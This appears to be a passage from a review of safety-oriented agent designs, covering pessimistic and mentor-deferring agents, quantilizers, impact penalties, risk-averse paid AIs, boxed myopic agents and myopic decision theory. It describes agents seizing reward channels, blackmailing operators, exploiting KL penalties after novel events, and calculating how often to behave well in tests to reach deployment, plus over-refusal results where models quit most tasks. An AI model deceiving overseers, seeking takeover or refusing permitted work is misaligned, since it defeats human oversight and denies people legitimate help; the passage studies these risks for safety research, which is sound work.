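A lower β might still prevent some important failures. Cohen imagines an agent that thinks its reward could depend either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a keyboard. An ordinary agent that gave enough weight to the keyboard hypothesis would try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that kept both hypotheses would expect this to upset the operators, so it would give the plan a low value. Both hypotheses fit the evidence well, so β wouldn't have to be extreme to include them. The paper offers this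 only as motivation, and says that reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar protection from a simpler design. Its agent averages over all its world-models in the ordinary way, but the models allow for rewards as low as −L, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. If it gives probability p to a permanent drop to −L, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value is −1 or lower, so a p of 2/(L + 1) is always enough to trigger a handover, which is 0.2% when L = 999.

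The agent also lets a randomly chosen mentor take over occasionally, and less often over time, in case the mentor knows a better strategy. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but slightly more than T^(2/3) of the first T steps. This improves on the 2020 result, which gave no rate and allowed only one mentor. The safety guarantee is that the agent will never cause an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event and C is a fixed constant.

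Every extra bit of complexity therefore doubles the L that people need, and the possible cost in requests doubles too. The expected number of steps on which low expected value forces the agent to hand over is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)).

With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a starting weight of one in a million on the truth, this comes to about 1.4 million steps. This is an upper limit, so the real number could be much smaller, and Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to find out whether a practical balance exists. They also acknowledge that if an outcome requires better performance than the mentors are capable of, and L is high enough to cover that outcome, the agent can't reach it. Bolder mentors might help, if people could verify that they were safe. Another unsolved problem is that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

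### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

The agents above have to reason about every possible world, which makes them impossible to run. The agent in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) instead judges whether its current situation resembles earlier ones. At each step, it sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm, and the agent's score is the product of these chances over all steps. A 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step gives only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent never observes these chances, so it can learn only by asking the mentor.

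To avoid asking every time, it has to apply the mentor's answer in one situation to another. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be what the mentor would do in x. The assumption, called local generalization, is that for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them and λ is a fixed number. In other words, using the mentor's answer from a similar situation can be only slightly more dangerous than using the right one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could still hold, but only with a measure of distance that put the two spots far apart.

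Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides situations into many small regions and sets the right action in each one independently, so an answer in one region doesn't help in another. An agent that asks too rarely will keep entering regions it knows nothing about and have to guess.

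They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies from this class and asks the mentor for help at random moments to learn which ones match. It also asks before taking an action if the mentor has never chosen that action in a similar enough situation. The random questions keep mistakes rare, while the similarity rule keeps each one small. If n numbers describe a situation, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of requests grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which is slower than T, so the agent asks less and less often.

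An agent that does nothing useful can easily avoid catastrophe, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to earning reward in a world that never resets. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but then acts independently. If the agent's first action traps it somewhere terrible, it falls short of the mentor at every later step. Some earlier work compared the two only in the situations the agent had reached, and so would have counted the trapped agent as a success, because no action could help it by then. Under assumptions similar to those of the 2024 work, the total shortfall in reward and the number of requests for help both grow at most roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

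These rates are good only if n is small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they allow requests on about 3% of a million steps if n = 1, 53% if n = 10 and 93% if n = 100. A camera image has many thousands of pixels. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is "not ready for practical usage", and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of requests considerably. Their agent also never sees its reward, so, unlike Cohen and Hutter's, it couldn't discover that heads gives more reward than tails.

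### From ideal learners to neural networks

All these guarantees depend on a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses a complete list of world-models, and the 2025 algorithm uses a perfect measure of distance, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody knows how to build such a detector for neural networks.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When it could be anywhere in testing, the network ignored it and kept heading right. They then let the network ask an expert player for its next move whenever it was unsure what to do. This help improved its results, even when it asked rarely, but it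 would have done better by asking at random moments. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin. Using a separate detector of unusual images to decide when to ask did no better than asking at random.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two systems on the test levels themselves to decide when the network should ask. One received the game's images, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the network's internal representation of the game. It asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%), and mostly near ledges. This suggests that the network didn't represent the coin at all, since in training it could win just by going right. That is a serious problem for asking, and also for worst-case reasoning, because Cohen and Hutter's proof needs a world-model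 in which the new event leads to ruin, and a network that doesn't represent the event can't supply one.

Training on the situations a policy handles worst might help keep it from learning the wrong goal. In ordinary training, a policy with the wrong goal scores almost as well as one with the right goal if the situations that distinguish them are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the policy to minimise its largest shortfall from the best possible score in any situation, so that a rare situation matters as much as a common one. Policies trained this way learned the wrong goal less often, though they still sometimes did. The method also requires at least some situations in training that distinguish the two goals.

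Researchers already use a simpler form of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of data and can't experiment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from the estimated value of each action, with a larger penalty where there is less data. Many common methods go further and in effect give every action outside the data the lowest possible reward, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). This is close to the zero-reward copy in Cohen and Hutter's proof, except that the agent has no mentor to ask. For richer world-models, Cohen suggested training an adversary to look for a simple model that fits the past and makes the agent's plan look bad. Ebtekar and Cohen hope existing methods could be adapted to build something like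 their ideal agent, because neural networks seem to favour simple explanations much as it does.

People could also put the worst-case rule into a guardrail, like the one in Bengio's proposal for an AI without goals. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) puts an upper bound on the probability of harm by taking the worst case over the theories still plausible. Suppose the chance of harm from an action is 1% under a theory with 99% probability, and 50% under a theory with 1% probability. The average is about 1.5%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action if it used the average. If it used the worst case and counted the less probable theory as plausible, it would block the action. As with β, someone has to decide how improbable a theory must be before the system can ignore it.

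Developers can try simply telling a language model to stop when it is unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models with 144 simulated tasks, such as moving money or granting someone access to a house. The instructions left out important details. When the prompt allowed the models to quit, their safety scores rose by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. When it required them to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

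On average this looks like a very good trade-off, but the results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet more than doubled its safety score, from 1.01 to 2.22, by quitting 72% of the tasks. Its helpfulness hardly changed, but that was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, so it had little room to fall. GPT-4o quit 58% of the tasks, and its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. The smallest Llama model never quit under the strict instruction. GPT-5's result was the most encouraging. It quit only 12% of the tasks, but its safety score rose from 1.78 to 2.11 while its helpfulness slipped from 1.96 to 1.91, which suggests that better models may be better at telling when to stop. Bonagiri and colleagues chose tasks in which stopping was often the right thing to do, so their results don't show how often the same instruction would make a model abandon ordinary work that it could have done safely.

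## Agents that stay close to human behaviour, limit side effects or avoid gambles

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent needs a mentor it can ask and a list of every way the world might work. Other designs have fewer requirements and still provide some caution. The oldest keeps an agent close to what people already do, on the grounds that people rarely cause catastrophes.

### Choosing from what people might do

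In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability that a person would take each possible action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under D. At q = 1 it imitates people. As q approaches 0, it gets closer to always taking the best action a person might conceivably take.

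Throwing away the other actions makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the human level. Suppose people cause a disaster with one action in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one with at most 1 action in 10,000, which could add up to a 10% risk over 1,000 actions. The true figure reaches this limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same cap on harm does better, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015).

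The designer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous, only that people rarely take them. People rarely try to seize vast resources, so a quantilizer rarely will either. It is also unlikely to build a maximiser and hand over its job, a loophole open to agents that need only achieve a good enough result.

This protection disappears if people want the agent to be much cleverer than they are. With q = 0.01, the agent has ideas about as good as a person's best in a hundred. For ideas as good as a person's best in a million, it needs q = 0.000001, which raises the limit on the risk of disaster in the example to 100%.

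Long tasks are also a problem, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The 10% figure depends on people being equally safe in every situation the agent gets into, but a series of ordinary-looking steps could lead to a much more dangerous one. If the agent makes a fresh choice at each step, every step of a harmful plan can become 100 times as likely. A three-step plan that a person would carry out one time in a trillion could then happen one time in a million. The agent could instead choose once among complete plans. This restores the limit of 1/q for the whole task, but the agent then benefits from the selection only once.

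Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. He splits the agent's true performance into the reward U that the designer wrote down and a hidden part I that the designer left out. Suppose the hidden part can only be a loss, and that people's own behaviour loses at most k from it on average. The quantilizer's expected performance is then at least

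E_Q[U] − k/q.

The guarantee weakens if the hidden part can also be a large gain. For example, a hospital robot might get a reward for each patient it sees, while the nurses it imitates sometimes stop to comfort people, which the designer forgot to reward. Nurses who do this see fewer patients, so a quantilizer with a small q discards this behaviour first. Carey proves that if the hidden gains have no upper limit but the losses do, either pure imitation or pure maximisation gives a better guarantee.

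He also tested quantilizers on three games with badly chosen rewards. In one, a car earned reward for being far to the right, although the aim was to reach the finish line. In another, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel. The third was a pinball game in which players could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. Imitating human players worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the games, and a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. These results are good evidence that staying close to human behaviour prevents reward hacking, but they only weakly support the claim that quantilizing adds much to imitation.

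### When the imitation is uncertain

Nobody has a list of what people would do in every situation, so in practice D has to be a model trained to imitate them. Developers of language models already depend on something similar. They first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward, with a penalty for departing from the original predictions. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

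KL(π‖β) = Σ_a π(a) · log₂(π(a)/β(a)),

where π is the new policy and β is the imitator. Always taking an action that the imitator would take one time in 1,000 costs about 10 bits. At one time in a million it costs about 20 bits, and if the imitator would never take the action, the cost is infinite.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the penalty look safer than it is. A good imitator is uncertain what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it has to give some probability to actions that no person would take. Suppose people would never disable an alarm during a power cut, but the imitator's training data includes no power cuts and it gives disabling the alarm a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that disables the alarm then diverges from the imitator by about 10 bits, even though its divergence from real people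 would be infinite. A quantilizer that used this imitator with q = 0.01 could disable the alarm up to 10% of the time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the cost of misbehaving can be very low. Their ideal imitator has a weighted list of models of the person, and gives more weight to simpler ones. Take any event E that has never happened. For every model on the list, there is another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then pursues reward as hard as possible. As with the zero-reward copy in Cohen and Hutter's proof, no earlier evidence can count against this second model. That copy kept the agent cautious, but this one gives it cover. Once E has happened, the agent can follow a policy with nearly the highest possible reward at a total cost of at most about

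K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

As before, K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event. K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the agent's utility function, and it is tiny if the agent just adds up rewards. The third term is the length of the shortest program that outputs a number combining the agent's target v with ξ, the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d is small.

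The limit applies to the agent's whole lifetime rather than to each step, so an average of 0.1 bits per step allows 1,000 bits over 10,000 steps. The agent could behave exactly like the imitator for most of that time, wait for something unprecedented and simple to describe, and then use nearly all 1,000 bits at once.

More data on human behaviour hardly helps, because the agent needs an event that has never happened, and the simplest such event gets more complicated extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of training. Other ways of measuring the distance from human behaviour can be worse. If the agent's probabilities may differ from a person's by 1% in total, the agent can act like a person 99% of the time and do something no person would do in the remaining 1%.

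The theorem proves that a bad policy exists within the limit, but not that training will find it. Cohen and colleagues accept that the systems of 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way. But when they fine-tuned a language model, Mixtral, they found that it rarely ruled out simple behaviours and that reinforcement learning exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

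Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps the most plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks the person for help. Suppose one model gives 0.9 to waiting and 0.1 to restarting a machine, while another gives 0.5 to waiting, 0.4 to restarting and 0.1 to disabling the alarm. The imitator waits with probability 0.5, restarts with probability 0.1, never disables the alarm, and asks for help with probability 0.4. As long as the correct model is among those it keeps, it never makes an action more likely than the person would. An agent that stays close to the imitator therefore stays close to the person.

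This changes the rule from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It fixes the problem in theory, but people have to be available to answer, as they do for the pessimistic agent. Nobody can run the ideal version either, and Cohen and colleagues say they lack the tools to test it.

### Leaving other options open

An agent can limit the damage it does without imitating anyone, if there is some way to measure how much it is changing the world. Alex Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, uses the agent's own ability to achieve other goals as the measure. The designer gives the agent its main reward R and several auxiliary rewards, which can have nothing to do with the task. For each auxiliary reward i, Q_i(s, a) is the total the agent could earn if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The agent compares this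 with what it could earn after a baseline action a₀, usually doing nothing:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, a₀).

The designer sets λ, and a higher value makes the agent more cautious.

For example, suppose doing nothing leaves the agent able to earn 10 from each of three auxiliary rewards. Knocking down a wall would earn a main reward of 1, but change the three totals to 10, 4 and 13. Ignoring sign, the changes add up to 9, and the original totals add up to 30, so the penalty is 9/30 × λ, or 0.3λ. At λ = 2 the action is worth 0.4, and the agent knocks down the wall. At λ = 4 it is worth −0.2, so the agent leaves the wall alone.

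The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it penalises an agent for disabling an off switch or collecting a lot of money, both of which the instrumental argument predicts.

Turner and his co-authors tested the method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) on gridworlds, which are tiny simulated environments where an agent moves from square to square. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes this work. Versions of the agent compared well with a method that preserves the agent's ability to reach different states. Surprisingly, the agent was still careful and effective when the auxiliary rewards were random. The paper's explanation is that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it yet. This is plausible for a broken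 wall, which gets in the way of many goals at once, but less convincing for harm to people that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged.

Choosing the baseline is also hard, as two small environments designed by Victoria Krakovna show. In the first, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who wants to eat it, and the agent should leave it alone. In the second, a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the agent should rescue it. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, eating the sushi counts as a change, so the agent has a reason to interfere. If it compares the world with how things would be had it never acted, the baseline includes a broken vase, so the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward for the rescue.

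Turner's formula avoids both mistakes by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe. But doing nothing is sometimes terrible. If a robot surgeon stopped halfway through an operation, the patient would die, so finishing the operation would count as a large impact.

Stuart Armstrong, who invented utility indifference, argues in *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* that such rules are too "syntactic" because they amount to a formula for not moving too far from a baseline and can't distinguish good side effects from bad ones. His example is an AI surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at its usual level. He has also objected that an agent could build another agent that changes the world a great deal while the first agent's own abilities stay about the same.

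A more recent paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), tries to solve the smaller problem of choosing λ. It replaces the Q-values with any scoring function and adjusts λ while the agent is working, which guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. The limit is useful for mistakes that people can notice and survive, such as deleting the wrong file, but it offers little protection against a catastrophe, because a low long-run rate still allows one to happen.

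### Paying an AI that dislikes gambles

The methods above all try to stop an agent from doing harm in pursuit of its goals. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by the research organisation Forethought, propose a second safeguard in case those goals turn out to be wrong. They imagine an AI that wants to make paperclips. If it openly starts making them, people will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. People could pay it for its work and, after some vetting, let it spend the money as it likes, so that it would have something to lose.

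This would be extremely expensive if the AI were neutral about risk, meaning that it valued a gamble at its average payout. Suppose it thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world, and a 51% chance of getting its money if it cooperates. It would then cooperate only for about 98% of everything it could seize. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want to train AIs to have a utility function close to

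u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how much it dislikes risk. With α = 0.01, the first $100 raises its utility from 0 to 0.63, and the next $100 raises it only to 0.86. However rich the AI gets, its utility never exceeds 1. It would take $40 for certain over a coin toss for $100, because it values the toss at about $38.

To find the payment x that prevents a rebellion, suppose that the AI ends up with nothing if its rebellion fails or if people break their promise. A successful rebellion makes it so rich that its utility is practically 1. Rebelling is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The AI prefers to cooperate when

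1 − e^(−0.01x) > 0.5/0.51,

which means that e^(−0.01x) must be less than 1/51. Taking logarithms gives x > 100 · ln 51 ≈ 393.18, so $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, this is worth about 10 cents a day. The size of the prize for taking over doesn't matter, because the AI gets almost no extra utility from being richer than that.

More generally, if p is the chance of payment and r is the chance of a successful rebellion, the payment has to exceed

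(1/α) · ln(p/(p − r)).

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.5, the required payment is only about $70, but if r rises to 0.995, no payment is enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI nearly certain of success would rebel. They hope that people could first pay weaker AIs to admit they have the wrong goals and to help make later systems safe. A risk-averse AI might also turn down every deal and wait until it was more certain of winning.

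If α is too high, the AI has a different fault. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it.

| α | Payment that prevents rebellion | 51% chance of $394, or 99% chance of stealing $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral about risk) | 98% of everything it could seize | Takes the offer |
| 0.000001 | About $3.9 million | Takes the offer |
| 0.01 | About $394 | Takes the offer |
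| 0.1 | About $39 | Steals |

At α = 0.1, $10 gives the AI most of the utility it could ever have, so it cares mainly about certainty. Thornley and MacAskill accept a wide range of values of α, since even a few million dollars might be a reasonable price for the work of a very powerful AI.

They recommend this utility function because an AI that has it makes the same choices however rich it is. This means it won't take more risks as its savings grow, and trainers can tell which choice is correct without knowing what it already owns. The AI can still take risks on its employer's behalf. Most hedge fund traders are careful with their own money, but funds pay them in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's.

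The proposal works for almost any goal that money can help with, so developers don't have to get the goal right. But it could be dangerous with some goals that sound good. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that is this averse to risk and cares only about human welfare. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly, because of a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. Thornley and MacAskill advise companies not to combine strong risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation, and think risk aversion fits better with AI that follows instructions within limits.

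The AI also has to believe that people will pay. Developers control nearly everything it sees, and it will probably come across many fake offers. Thornley and MacAskill mainly suggest actually paying AIs, so that they can see a long record of kept promises. Developers' reputation for honesty would also help against criminals or hostile AIs that tried to bribe the AI. An AI with α = 0.01 would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developer to a 50% chance of the whole universe from someone else.

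### Measuring and training risk aversion

Without special training, current models are somewhat risk-averse, but far less than this plan requires. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's average value a model would give up for certainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% for gambles worth $10 on average, and about 15% for those worth $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from roughly zero to 8% over the same range. Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

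This is far from the target. Offered a coin toss for $20 million or nothing, a model that gave up 15% of the expected value would exchange the toss for $8.5 million, while an AI with α = 0.01 would exchange it for about $69. If a constant α explained the model's answer, α would be roughly 0.00000003, and the payment needed to prevent rebellion in the earlier example would be about $130 million.

Developers also can't assume that all their models have the same attitude to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates a model's assessment of how risky a situation is from its decision about what to do, and finds that some models have stable attitudes to risk, but that these differ from model to model. Ordinary safety training can shift these attitudes. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) studied 30 models and found that training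 them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk. Too much of this training led to investment forecasts so cautious that anyone who followed them could have severely underinvested.

Thornley and MacAskill suggest training risk aversion directly, by letting AIs choose between small gambles with real money. They also propose adding payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, so that each point of reward raises the AI's target utility by the same amount. If a point is worth 0.1 of utility and α = 0.01, the first point pays $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31, ignoring discounting. Later points pay more because each extra dollar adds less to the target utility. An AI with that utility function would then choose the policy that earns the most reward on average, so the same training can make an AI more capable and more risk-averse.

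The hard part is making risk aversion learned on small gambles carry over to the chance to take over the world, which nobody can safely use for training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested a toy version of this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles, then gave it imaginary choices with astronomically large prizes, between a safe option that stood for cooperating with people and a long shot that stood for rebellion. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70%, and training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%. The risk aversion carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, which is impressive, but a model that still fails to cooperate 30% of the time is a poor safeguard. Zhang and colleagues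 say that making it reliable is an open problem.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing the desired character instead. They wrote short constitutions with the target utility function and lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". For two Qwen models and two of Google's Gemma models, they put the constitution in one copy's prompt and trained another copy to behave the same way without it. They used open-ended situations rather than gambles with stated odds.

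The method worked about as well as training on examples when the test was a simple choice between gambles. On the Qwen models, it did much better than training on examples when the format changed, for instance when the choice was part of a longer task. The best versions then made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on examples. This comparison slightly favours the method, since it uses the best of 12 constitutions for each model. On the Gemma models, training on examples did as well or better.

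Some of the caution was also too crude. The larger Gemma model rejected a whole set of gambles that it should have narrowly accepted. An AI like that could have the same fault as the one that steals $10, though its answers about imaginary money may be a poor guide to its behaviour with real money. Training had one large side effect that Dhoot and colleagues did not intend. All four models became more myopic about reward, tending more to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

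## Agents that ignore the later consequences of their actions

Dhoot and colleagues accidentally made their models more short-sighted. Other researchers want to build short-sighted agents, because an agent that gives no weight to the future has no reason to keep itself running, hoard resources or wait for a better moment to misbehave. A designer can make the agent ignore rewards that arrive after a certain time, its effects on other agents, or how long it will keep running. These designs describe how an ideal agent would choose, but they don't establish whether training would produce one.

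### Rewards that end when the door opens

The most direct way to make an agent myopic is to set its discount factor γ to 0. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger illustrate the effect with a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 in the current episode (one game or one conversation, for example) and −10 in the next. An agent with γ = 0.9 values pressing the button at 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so it doesn't press it. An agent with γ = 0 values pressing it at 1, so it does. Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press the button, because an agent that doesn't is giving up reward now for more later, as is an agent that behaves well in training only so that people will deploy it.

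An agent that looks only one step ahead can't do much, so *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) lets its agent plan for a whole episode. This could be dangerous on its own, since the agent that looked four steps ahead in the off-switch example disabled the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore also arrange the agent's surroundings so that influence over the outside world can't benefit the agent before the episode ends.

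The agent BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the agent immediately gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step of the episode, and the door opens only after that.

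Suppose an agent finds a way to persuade its operator to go out and help it take over the world. For an ordinary reward-maximiser, this might be the best plan, since it could then give itself the highest reward forever. BoMAI would gain nothing, because the operator has to leave the room to carry out the plan, and by then the agent already has all the reward it is designed to maximise. If the episode has 100 steps and the operator leaves after 40, the plan could even reduce its reward by 60 points.

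Inside the room, the agent still has an incentive to give answers the operator finds convincing, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think this is tolerable because people could discover the fault and try again. They also suggest putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides, with both losing if the door opens early.

They worry more about blackmail. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They answer that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat any threat by leaving and doing nothing. This is reassuring about open threats, but less so about the risk that the operator unknowingly carries out a harmful plan.

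BoMAI learns with help from a mentor, a different person from the operator. Before each episode, the agent estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor choose all the actions. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. Cohen and colleagues prove that, like the pessimistic agent, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while deferring to the mentor less and less often. The proof again assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, and nobody could run this agent either.

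The safety proof is harder because the agent acts on its beliefs about the room, planning each episode with the single most probable world-model. In one world-model, its reward is the number the operator types, while in another it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two fit the evidence equally well if nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the stored number.

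Cohen and colleagues favour the harmless model by penalising memory. A world-model can use unlimited memory between episodes, but each extra bit it uses during an episode multiplies its starting weight by b, a number between 0 and 1. With b = 0.01, three extra bits cut a model's starting weight to a millionth of what it would otherwise be. A model of the room alone can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. A model in which outside events affect the current reward must also track those events, so it should need more memory.

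The proof depends on that last step, which is an assumption. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent could raise its current reward by affecting the outside world needs more memory than the true model does. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer running the agent. Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as b approaches 0.

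Their evidence for the memory assumption comes from ten simulated environments on a public leaderboard. Successful neural networks tended to be wider in more complicated environments, from 8 units for balancing a pendulum to 1,600 for a walking robot on rough ground. They acknowledge that this is weak support. It compares unrelated environments, while the assumption is about one room with and without the world around it.

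The theorem also applies only in the long run. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans. This argument is fairly convincing because the mentor could teach the agent about the door in the first few episodes.

### Choices that seem to affect nobody else

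An agent deceives people because it expects them to react. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger (2021) propose an agent that chooses as if nobody will react to its actions. Their lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) modifies causal decision theory, in which an agent judges each action by what it would cause. The agent uses a causal model, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it influences. Under LCDT, it cuts the last arrow on every path from its current decision to any other decision, including its own later ones, and uses a fixed guess about each of those decisions instead.

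To see how this blocks deception, suppose that a badly trained agent goes through a test and then, if it passes, real deployment. It can't tell which stage it is in. If it misbehaves in the test, it gets 1 and people stop it. If it misbehaves in deployment, it gets 4. It gets 0 if it behaves well throughout. An agent that misbehaves with probability d at each stage can expect

d + 4d(1 − d),

which is highest when d = 5/8, at about 1.56. Always misbehaving would give it only 1. The best strategy is therefore to behave well 3/8 of the time, in the hope of getting through the test to the larger prize.

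LCDT removes an agent's reason to hide bad goals, though it does not improve them. An LCDT agent treats the overseer's decision as fixed, so it sees nothing to gain from behaving well in a test. It does expect to gain from misbehaving if it has been deployed, so it always misbehaves, and people catch it in the test.

The same reasoning stops an agent stuck behind a locked door from asking a person to open it, because the agent treats the person's decision as independent of the request. If a person rates its answers, the agent has no reason to prefer a good answer to a bad one. In a comment on the post, Koen Holtman points out that an LCDT agent whose reward comes from a human would consider a random policy as good as any other. He thinks the design could work well if an automatic sensor supplied the reward instead, because the agent would then have less reason to manipulate bystanders.

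Shimi and Hubinger's answer is to use such agents as imitators, which try to produce whatever a wise person, or a large group of people consulting each other, would say in their place. An agent can do this without anyone reacting to its output, so ignoring its later influence doesn't make it a worse imitator. They also tried a weaker version, in which the agent ignores its influence only after that influence has passed through a set number of other decisions. Even when that number was one, the agent went back to deceiving people.

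The protection depends on the agent recognising other agents. If its model represents a person as a mass of cells, with no part labelled as an agent, it cuts no arrows and can still manipulate the person. The agent can also pursue long-term plans that don't depend on anyone else's decisions. Shimi and Hubinger describe an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to continue the work anyway.

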